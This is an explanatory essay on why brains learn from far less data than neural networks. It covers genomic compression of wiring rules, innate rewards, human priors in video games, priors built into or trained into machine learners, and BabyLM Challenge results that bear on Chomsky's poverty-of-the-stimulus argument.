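A full wiring diagram of the brain would take far more information than the genome can hold. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion synapses. Specifying which of the 100 billion neurons one connection targets takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. All the connections together need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 460 terabytes, or roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even one bit per synapse would come to 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

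A small animal's genome has enough room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which connects to which needs only about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds around 200 million bits.

Zador argues that larger genomes must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. For example, the short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. More realistic rules depend on a cell's type or surface molecules, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it is useful because a short set of rules cannot record the accidents of one ancestor's life and has to capture what works in general.

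In support, he notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given us a bigger one. But much of a lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences that carry little information, which weakens this evidence.

He argues that wiring rules give an animal a scaffold for learning as well as finished behaviour. The first time young rats explore outside the nest, they form an internal map of space using cells that each become active in one place. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but the rat has to learn their contents.

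The genome's 750 megabytes are a lot of room for priors, though far too little for a wiring diagram. In the earlier Occam bound example, a prior that was better by 990 bits saved the learner about 68,600 examples, and the genome could hold six million times as many bits. Most DNA has other functions, or none, but even a thousandth of it could speed up learning a great deal.

### Compressing a trained network

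Zador's laboratory later tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network, which stands in for the genome, to build a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates all the larger network's weights.

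The experimenters trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used the small network to generate a new large one. They repeated this 500 times, then tested the generated network on new images without training it further.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Weights in the small network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
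|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A random network would score 10 per cent on either task. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task lowered the score to that level, so the score depended on how the weights were arranged. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

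The results on data efficiency are mixed. On the photographs, the generated networks started ahead but improved at the same rate as any other network with the same score. They needed fewer examples to reach a given level only because they had skipped the early part of the learning curve. On new tasks, their learning speed depended on what they had inherited. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. But when the experimenters generated only the first layer of the photograph network and trained the whole network on house numbers, it got half of them right after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for a network given the original, uncompressed first layer. Inheriting the last two layers, which were specific to the photographs, slowed learning. If this holds for brains, evolution should save the most data by fixing the early stages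 of perception and leaving the later ones open.

The experiment proves that compact rules for a working network can exist, but it gives little evidence that natural selection could find them. The small network copied weights that the large one had learned, whereas a parent can't pass on its learned synapses through its eggs or sperm. The training also used plenty of data. For the photographs, it took 5,000 passes through the training set, ten in each of 500 rounds, so most of the experience came during the network's simulated evolution rather than its lifetime. The compression is also still far less than a brain would need. *DNA to AI*, Diamond's press release from Zador's institution, puts the required compression at 400,000-fold, close to the figure above.

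### Innate rewards

Besides wiring, a genome can determine how synapses change with experience, which amounts to setting a learning rule. It also controls when some learning can happen. For example, the period for imprinting closes within a chick's first week. The genome also directs the development of the eyes and the rest of the body, and determines what an animal finds rewarding or unpleasant.

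The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks that last item matters most. In 2016 he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain trains itself on many objectives, or loss functions in machine-learning terms, which vary by region and change as an animal grows up. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Marblestone has since argued that these loss functions were a more important product of evolution than the rest of the learning machinery. One of his reasons is that a reward such as "stay near the first large thing that moves" takes very few bits to write down but can shape millions of synapses, by ensuring that a chick spends its first days looking at an object from many angles. Marblestone also points out that the older, deeper parts of the brain, which house many innate drives, have a much greater variety of cell types than the cortex, where a lot of learning happens.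 One would expect this if the genome used most of its instructions on drives.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written at length about innate drives, doubts that they explain data efficiency. He agrees that they determine what people come to want, but he attributes most of the gap to an undiscovered learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and plans with it. AlphaStar supports his view. Its reward for winning was clear, yet it needed at least a thousand times as much play as a person. Marblestone could answer that a win at the end of a long game is a poor training signal, and that evolution supplies many smaller rewards along the way. Rewards for curiosity have helped game-playing agents with this problem.

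Byrnes seems more likely to be right about skills such as StarCraft, for which specific rewards can't have evolved. Marblestone's view fits imprinting and early social learning better. Nobody has yet given a network a realistic set of animal drives and measured how much data they save, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Does evolution count as pretraining?

Zador suggests that training a network on labelled data is as much like evolution as learning, because evolution has already done for animals some of what training does for a network. That took hundreds of millions of years and, by his count, quadrillions of lives. If he is right, pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together, and animals could turn out to need as much data as networks, or even more.

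Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which assumes one byte per base, but the correct figure of 750 megabytes strengthens his argument. He thinks that evolution found good settings and loss functions for the learner, and that the brain does the equivalent of training its parameters within one lifetime.

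One reply is that evolution doesn't need to store weights in full. Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 10 terabytes, or about 13,000 times the size of a genome, and the small network for BeamRider was already compressed by a factor of about 3,500. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out an inherited starting point that replaces much of pretraining. But a language model's weights also hold an enormous number of separate facts that no short rule could generate, and Patel is surely right that nobody inherits those.

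Counting lives also exaggerates how much information evolution has accumulated. Quadrillions of lives are not comparable to quadrillions of tokens, because training corrects a network on every token, while natural selection acts on roughly one result per life, the number of surviving offspring.

Patel points out that even pretrained models need far more examples than an educated adult to learn a new skill. This gap is harder to explain by evolution. Evolution can explain why a day-old rat links feeling ill to its food, and perhaps why a chick expects hidden objects to continue to exist. But it can't have prepared anyone for a programming language, so people must learn those quickly because they inherit something more general, because of what they have already learned, or both.

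## What happens when priors are taken from people or given to machines?

People did not evolve to play video games, but most can finish a simple new one within minutes. This may be because of what they already assume about the world. Researchers have tested this explanation by disguising games, which should slow people down if it is right, and by giving machines similar assumptions, which should speed them up.

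### Disguising a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made several disguised versions of the game without changing the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal.

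| What the experimenters changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gravity pulled sideways | About 3 | More than 3.3 |
| The arrow keys worked in reverse | About 3 | More than 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder took an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the key, door, ladders and dangers | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures filled the empty space, hiding what a player could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
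| Dangerous things looked pleasant and useful things looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures filled the empty space, and every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the object cues were missing at once | 20 | 40 |

Players worked out what to do from the pictures. In the original game, nearly all took the key before going to the door, but when plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did. More general assumptions had an even larger effect. The decoys added another 3.4 minutes, because players could no longer head for whatever stood out. Making every platform and ladder look different added 2.9 minutes to the version with textures, because players could no longer see that what worked on one ladder would work on the next.

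Without any of these cues, people wandered almost at random, and many said they finished only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the experimenters more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

Even in this version, players could still use much of what they knew. Things still fell downwards, and the left key still moved the figure left. Players could also find their way around a space, expect the platforms to be in the same place after each death, and guess that the game had a goal. Dubey and colleagues then made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They struggled to finish it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

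A disguised game might simply be harder to make out, so the experimenters also tested a reinforcement-learning agent that knew nothing about keys or ladders. The original game was too hard for such agents, so they used a smaller one. A standard agent still did not come close to finishing in 10 million steps, so they switched to one with an added reward for curiosity. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what a player could climb made no significant difference to this agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things looked different, probably because this violated the assumption about repeated patterns built into its convolutional network. These results include only runs in which the agent succeeded.

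The full disguise slowed people about elevenfold. On the undisguised small game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. If the disguise slowed people elevenfold on this game too, the agent would still need about 120 times as many inputs as people would. These priors explain a good part of the gap in this game, but probably not all.

Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it came across prizes hidden in the empty space.

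### A game player with built-in concepts

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built human-like assumptions into a program called EMPA. It has a vocabulary for describing games in terms of objects, physics, agents and goals. Each kind of object may stay still, move at random, fly like a projectile, or chase or avoid something. When two objects touch, any of 14 types of event can follow, such as one object destroying the other. A game ends when no objects of a particular kind are left.

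With only ten kinds of object, this vocabulary can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA gives them all equal weight at the start, so it needs about 125 bits of information to identify the right one. Its prior is the restriction to games the vocabulary can describe, which excludes, for example, games in which objects destroy each other from a distance.

As it plays, EMPA scores the possible descriptions by how well they explain what has happened so far, and uses the best one as a simulator to plan its moves. It also brings together kinds of object that have not yet touched, because those collisions are the most informative.

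Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, which were simpler than the Atari games they resembled. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, so people couldn't rely on knowing what a key or a monster looks like. Efficiency was the share of a game's levels that a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and beat them on about two thirds. Double DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People generally finished within 1,000 actions, a point at which such programs are still acting at random.

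EMPA had large advantages, though. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to look at a screen. The games were also written in the same language that EMPA used to describe them, so a correct description was almost always available. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in a world that this language describes less well.

EMPA's data efficiency depended on its vocabulary of concepts and also on methods of exploring and planning that used them. When the experimenters replaced its deliberate exploration with random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, it failed to win many games, much as Double DQN did.

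### Training a prior into a language network

Writing assumptions by hand is much harder for language. An earlier program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi could learn many formal languages from ten or fewer examples. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. The program used Bayesian inference, which scores each candidate rule by combining its prior probability with its fit to the data, and its prior favoured rules with short definitions. But it could take up to a week to learn one formal language, which made it far too slow to learn English.

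McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning to try to transfer this preference to a network, which learns much faster. They drew a formal language at random from a similar prior, trained a copy of the network on some strings from that language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn the language better, and repeated this with thousands of languages.

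The researchers tested the meta-trained network on 56 formal languages that were new to it. It nearly matched the Bayesian program, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the program to perform equally well.

The gain on English was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between. Meta-training lowered it from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when data were scarce, lowering the perplexity of a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text from 57.4 to 51.2. The meta-trained network also did better on sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

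The network may have acquired something other than a preference for simple rules. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, meta-trained networks on collections of 5,000 languages that favoured either simple or complicated rules, and found no real difference between the two kinds of collection. Training on a single language could help as much if that language required counting, for example to keep the numbers of a's, b's and c's equal in every string. A type of network that can't learn to count gained nothing. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training installs useful mechanisms such as counters, although they did not look for a counter inside the networks.

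*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's network has a favourable starting point but no prior. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for at most 15 epochs when examples were few. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, its predictions for unseen strings got worse, whereas a Bayesian learner would normally keep to the right rule. They also trained it on 1,000 strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, with at most 16 of each. The network correctly predicted where strings should end for up to 38 of each letter, but not beyond. The Bayesian program learned the rule itself, so it can handle strings of any length.

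The disagreement is partly about what "prior" means. If a prior can be anything a learner brings to a task, then a good set of starting weights is one. But Well and colleagues are right that this network did not acquire the Bayesian program's prior. They are also right that the original test made the network and the program look more alike than they are, because it covered only the 25 most common strings.

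### Practice on grids before text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on data that had nothing to do with language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. They used 12-by-12 grids whose cells had ten possible states, and generated a new random rule for every sequence. They turned the successive grids into tokens and trained the model to predict the next token. Because the rule was always new, the model had to work it out from the earlier grids.

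After 164 million tokens of grid data, the model went through ordinary pretraining on web text, mathematics or computer code. It reached the final score of a model without the extra stage 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, and ended with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of web text. At a speed-up of 1.6, it needed only about 61 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, so each token of grid data replaced more than 200 tokens of text. Grids also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

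The benefit depended mostly on the attention layers, which let a model relate each token to earlier ones. Resetting them after the grid stage hurt performance most. Resetting the layers that process each token separately improved performance on web text, presumably because they had stored patterns specific to the grids. After the grid stage, the model also had 22 times as many components that detect earlier copies of the current pattern as a random network has. This fits Goodale's view that a general mechanism carries over.

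The gains on reasoning tests were modest. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. A 1.6-fold speed-up is also tiny compared with a language gap of thousands-fold or more, and Lee and colleagues haven't tested the method on training sets of trillions of tokens. However, the speed-up on web text was greater with the larger model, rising from 1.3-fold at 1.6 billion parameters to 1.6-fold at 3 billion.

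### Looking before labelling

A learner can also acquire a prior from images alone. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) showed a network unlabelled photographs before teaching it any categories. Each layer first applies fixed filters, most of which detect edges at a particular angle. It then keeps the combinations of filter outputs that vary most across photographs and discards the rest. This is a version of efficient coding, the theory that the brain represents as much information about natural scenes as its limited capacity allows.

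After training on 10,000 unlabelled photographs, the network had learned features that made sense to people. The experimenters collected images that strongly activated one part of the network and asked people which of two other groups of images matched them. People chose correctly 87 per cent of the time for this network, 68 per cent for an untrained network and 96 per cent for one trained on a million labelled images.

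The network then needed fewer examples to learn labelled categories than an identical network that started with random weights, even when Passi and colleagues included the unlabelled photographs in the count. The advantage was greatest when there were few categories to learn. The unlabelled stage also helped the network's activity predict responses in the human visual cortex, a great deal with 1,000 training images but little with 10,000.

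Both networks had the same edge filters, so this advantage must have come from the unlabelled photographs. The filters may have saved little data, because with ordinary labelled training the network learned at about the same rate as a standard one that had to learn its own.

### Children, networks and the shape of a modi

Whether a prior helps depends on what there is to learn. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught 24 children aged five to seven and a convolutional network invented categories, such as "modis", each based on shape, size or pattern. The learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then decided which new objects belonged to each category.

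When the pairs were easy to compare, children who saw a single labelled pair found every member of the shape and pattern categories but only 69 per cent of the members of the size categories. The network did best on size, scoring 91 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on pattern and 53 per cent on shape. Extra labels generally helped the network but made no reliable difference to the children. When the objects in a pair also differed in irrelevant ways, children scored near chance on size, while the network made no mistakes.

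The two sets of scores aren't quite comparable. The children's score counted only the members they found, so a child who said yes to every object would have scored 100 per cent, whereas the network also had to reject the wrong objects. But the experimenters told the network whether the objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, while the children had to judge that for themselves. The network also went through its examples 200 times. Even so, the reversal between shape and size is too large for the scoring to explain.

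A preference for shape probably helps children, because size is often a poor guide to what an object is. But children of this age have had years to learn that. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work in which simple networks developed a shape bias from only three or four examples, so the bias need not be innate.

### Where the priors come from, and what they leave unexplained

The amount of data a prior saved in these experiments depended largely on how well it fitted the task. EMPA's vocabulary matched its games almost perfectly, and it learned most of them hundreds or thousands of times faster than Double DQN. Meta-training on formal languages cut the data needed to learn other formal languages by a factor of about ten but helped little with English. Cellular automata resemble English even less than formal languages do, yet training on them still reduced the text needed by more than a third, apparently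 because working out a hidden rule is useful in almost any task.

None of this shows that people's priors came from evolution. Dubey and colleagues note that the priors that mattered most in their game are also those that babies show earliest. Babies treat objects as separate things by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they take about 18 months to tell a step they can manage from a cliff. We would expect an innate prior to appear early, but we would expect the same of anything babies can learn quickly from almost any experience. Some of the players' knowledge, such as what keys are for, must have come from experience. The machines got their priors from programmers or from training, so useful priors don't have to come from evolution.

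The experiments don't show that people and machines learn in the same way, either. In an online debate that included Byrnes, one participant argued from the two sets of game results that the human learning algorithm is probably similar to known ones, because a program with human-like priors can keep up with people, and people without those priors do badly. But EMPA isn't a deep network, as another participant objected, and it needed special methods of exploring and planning as well as its vocabulary. Disguising the game also slowed people only elevenfold, far less than the 1,300-fold gap. The rest of the gap could come from priors that players kept or from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

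Byrnes argues that if machines lacked only the priors that people pick up in childhood, an engineer could give a general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. This would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do, but no existing algorithm can do it. One reply is that a network able to learn this way would be too big for a car's computer, so size and computation are as much of an obstacle as the algorithm. Byrnes disagrees, and none of these experiments used a network large enough to settle the question.

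## Can a network learn language from what a child hears?

Chomsky's case for an innate grammar rests on examples such as English questions. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could infer from this either that the first "is" in the sentence moves or that the "is" of the main clause moves. These rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the "is" of the main clause gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

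Chomsky argued that children seldom hear a sentence that shows which rule is right, and that nobody teaches them this, yet they all settle on the rule about clauses. This is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. What a child hears fits many grammars, just as three points on a line also fit a curve, so the preference for the right grammar must come from the child. Chomsky called the innate constraints behind this preference universal grammar.

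Supporters of usage-based theories, such as the psychologist Michael Tomasello, agree that children need some inductive bias but deny that it has to be about grammar. On their account, a child first learns whole phrases such as "where's the ball?", then notices that one part can change, and slowly builds more general patterns. The child's ability to work out what other people mean helps with this. A child who keeps hearing one form where another would make sense also gets some evidence that the other form is not allowed. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued that linguists had rarely checked whether the decisive sentences were as rare as Chomsky's argument requires.

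Language models can partly test whether learning a language requires innate grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that these models have only soft, general-purpose preferences and no built-in rules of grammar. If one learned English grammar from as many words as a child hears, innate grammar would not be necessary to learn it, though children might still have it. A failure would prove less, because a network also lacks many other things that a child has.

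### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (the Strict-Small track). By Frank's upper estimate, a child hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million by the age of eight. The organisers hope to learn how people acquire language so efficiently and find training methods that universities can afford.

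Entrants may choose their own text within the limit, but the organisers also supply a corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having about 28 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and 8 million from other conversations. The conversations with children come from the CHILDES research collection, and a good part of them is the children's own speech.

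The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual adults score about 90 per cent, and the pooled judgements of 20 adults score 96. Bazin and colleagues consider adults a fair standard because several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

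### Two objectives in one network

GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024 and has served as a baseline ever since. It combines two ways of training a language model. A GPT-style model predicts each word from the words before it, while a BERT-style model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. If the hidden word in "The cat sat on the mat" is "sat", a BERT-style model can use "on the mat" as well as "The cat".

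In "the cat sat", a GPT-style model predicts "sat" at the position of "cat", while a BERT-style model predicts a hidden "sat" at the position of "sat". GPT-BERT shifts the BERT-style prediction one position to the left, so both objectives require it to output "sat" at the position of "cat". One set of weights can then learn from both objectives, which differ only in whether some words are hidden and whether the network can see later words.

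Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, trained versions of GPT-BERT on a mixture of predicting the next word and filling in hidden words, with next-word prediction making up about 94, 50 or 6 per cent. With only 10 million words of training text, the 50 per cent version averaged 57.3 on the organisers' language tasks when it could use context on both sides of a word, and 54.3 when it could use only what came before. A plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million words averaged 55.4, so GPT-BERT did roughly as well with a tenth of the text. We can't attribute the whole difference to the mixture of objectives, since GPT-BERT also has a different internal design and the organisers meant GPT-2 to be a naive baseline. Part of the benefit may come from hiding different words on each pass, which gives the model something new to predict when a sentence is repeated.

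### The scores so far

| Edition | BLiMP score with 10 million words | BLiMP score with 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner (ELC-BERT) | 80 | 85 |
| 2024 winner (GPT-BERT) | 81 | 86 |
| 2025 winners on language tasks (AMLM-Hard-Decay; Simple Diffusion) | 71 | 77 |
| 2026 public leaderboard | 67 to 73 among ten leading entries (September) | 81, the best score (May) |
| Plain GPT-2 on the BabyLM corpus | 66 | 75 |
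| Adults | about 90 individually, 96 pooled | |

The fall in 2025 doesn't mean the field went backwards. Entrants could go through their text as many times as they liked in the first two editions, but the organisers then set a limit of about ten passes. The 2025 Strict winner also averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below five of the six results for the organisers' own GPT-BERT baselines, which reached up to 63.0. The scoring method matters too. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports BLiMP scores of 75 to 79 for the 2026 GPT-BERT baselines and 77 for its own entry when the models can use only the preceding words.

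The 2026 figures come from the public leaderboard, not the official awards. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, recorded the Strict-Small standings on 8 September. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that read the literature and designed and ran experiments on its own. The entry scored 42.25 overall, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The Strict score is from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

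Large models don't do much better on BLiMP. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries from 2025 scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. Llama writes fluent, grammatical English, so a score somewhat below 90 need not mean that a model's grammar is poor. A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and word choice, and a minimal pair can only partly cancel out their effects.

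### What helped and what did not

Changes to the network or to its training objective have helped most. For example, AMLM-Hard-Decay hides a word more often if the model predicts it poorly. How a program cuts text into tokens also matters. One 2025 submission cut words into meaningful parts, as in "un-help-ful", and reported gains of about 20 per cent on a test of world knowledge and 40 per cent on a test of keeping track of objects. This modest prior about language apparently helped more than the formal-language prior that McCoy and Griffiths trained into their network.

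Many entrants have tried to imitate the order in which children meet language by starting with simple sentences. They ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but none of these hand-made curricula gave a consistent gain. Selecting examples based on the model's own predictions worked better. One method selected the examples that most influenced those predictions, and another selected the examples the model predicted least well. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the gains to grouping examples of similar influence or difficulty, not to moving from easy to hard. No parent could choose sentences this way, so the result is more useful to engineers than to psychologists.

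Some 2025 models with under 200 million parameters, however, did benefit from reading simplified text before the original. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a curriculum added 8.5 points on a supplementary test that includes questions and pronouns, but slightly lowered accuracy on BLiMP.

One team trained models to prefer suitable replies in conversations between children and their carers. The models got better at choosing replies, but their scores for grammar and world knowledge didn't change.

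Simulated interaction also brought limited gains. In the winning entry of the 2025 interaction track, a Llama model scored the learner's stories for readability, coherence and creativity, and the learner was rewarded based on those scores. Training this way on fewer than a million words made its stories more coherent and improved its tracking of objects. But it averaged only 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for a baseline that received corrections from a teacher and up to 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which had no teacher. A model that scores finished stories is also a poor substitute for a parent who responds to what a child is looking at or asking for.

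By 2026 no interactive entry had beaten the best text-only entries, and no entry that added captioned pictures had beaten the baselines, so Choshen and colleagues dropped both as separate tracks. Models trained on video from cameras that children wear are a better test of what seeing adds, because captioned pictures are not much like a child's surroundings.

Some recent gains came from text that another model had rewritten. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first at the time of submission in the new multilingual track, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese. Joining short fragments into longer passages raised its average from 39.5 to 45.8. Edman and Fraser then had a Qwen model shorten the English text, removing the "uh"s and repetitions, and translate it into the other two languages, which raised the average to 48.5. The Qwen model had itself trained on trillions of tokens, so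 the 100-million-word limit doesn't cover all the text that shaped the entry. The same is true of GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, because a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a language model.

### How much this tells us about children

Bazin and colleagues reviewed the winning entries and several related studies, and concluded that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any test of grammar. The models do worst on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. A transformer followed the rule about clauses 26 per cent of the time, and an older type of network 15 per cent.

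The same two networks were tested on pairs such as the grammatical "Which article did you file without reading?" and the ungrammatical "Which article did you file the report without reading?" They were right on 31 and 49 per cent of the pairs, and guessing would be right on 50 per cent. On PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs built around poverty-of-the-stimulus examples, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words of partly child-directed text and 69 per cent after 50 million. On the pairs that tested question formation, it scored barely above chance, and more text did not help.

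These failures are real, but they come from plain networks. GPT-BERT and the 2023 winner do much better than GPT-2 on BLiMP and might also do better here. There is less evidence about the winners. Another test scores, from −1 to 1, how much a model relies on rules about sentence structure rather than superficial ones, such as which of two words comes first. The 2023 winner scored 0.10 after 100 million words and −0.01 after 10 million, and most of the other entries relied more on the superficial rules.

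Bazin and colleagues also question how closely the training text resembles what a child hears. Child-directed speech made up about 11 per cent of the 2023 winner's text and 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's in 2024. In 2025 it made up 29 per cent of the Strict winner's text, while the Strict-Small winner used none. Nobody has established what share would be realistic, since children also overhear adults and listen to stories, and in some societies adults say little to them directly.

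Networks also train on the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words, which would take 83 years to hear at Frank's upper rate of a million a month. In their call for papers for *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) answered that people remember language and "can continue to access and learn from these memories". Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumption matters a great deal and that the organisers did not justify it. By 2026 the organisers judged hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, though they still allowed ten.

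People surely go back over some of what they have heard, as the organisers say, but they quickly forget the exact wording of most sentences, whereas a network is trained on the exact wording of every sentence ten times. The Strict-Small results are easier to compare with childhood because, even counting all ten passes, those models process no more than 100 million words, about as many as an eight-year-old has heard.

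Bazin and colleagues' argument from the content of the corpus is weaker. GPT-2 scored 61 per cent on BLiMP after 4.3 million words, whether these came from CHILDES or Wikipedia. They argue that realistic input should make a difference if networks learn as children do, so the two must learn differently. But no child has learned language from Wikipedia, so we don't know whether the difference would affect a child's grammar. The source of the text does affect networks' scores on some tests. On PoSH-Bench, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after 10 million words of the partly child-directed text and 49 per cent after as much Wikipedia. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (Binyamin, 2026) found that child-directed speech improved grammatical judgements in models of a single language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning.

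There is more direct evidence that networks and children learn differently. Children start to use "a" before "the", but a 2025 workshop paper found that BabyLM models learn "the" first. Several models also learn words in an order unrelated to children's, or even opposed to it.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but that the models' failures don't prove that children need a universal grammar either. That seems right for questions and the other rare constructions. A general-purpose learner can learn much of everyday grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and it learns most of that early. One family of networks trained on Wikipedia and books scored 59 per cent on BLiMP after a million words, 73 after 10 million and 80 after 100 million. But Chomsky's argument was always about the rare cases, so success on the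 common ones leaves most of it unanswered.

### Grammar without much reasoning

Small models are much further behind on tests that require knowledge of the world or reasoning about a situation. In EWoK, a test of elementary world knowledge, changing the context should change which of two sentences is more plausible. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best Strict entry in 2026 had reached only 59.5 when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* appeared. The ten leading Strict-Small entries that Yang and colleagues list scored from 36 to 41 on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5, and from 17 to 29 on a test of where an object is after someone has moved it. The 2025 version of the object test offered five answers to each question, so guessing would have scored 20.

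The 2025 entries that did about as well as Llama on BLiMP scored well below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at recognising when a speaker says too little or says something irrelevant.

These models also can't reliably learn a task from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the components needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Models may be able to develop these components without more English, since the model trained on cellular automata had many of them after 164 million tokens of grids.

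It isn't clear how much of this shortfall comes from a lack of words. GPT-BERT has between 31 and 120 million parameters and Llama has 70 billion, so the models differ in size as well as in the amount of text they were trained on. And a five-year-old who knows that a moved key is no longer in the drawer has usually learned this by looking for things rather than from sentences about keys.

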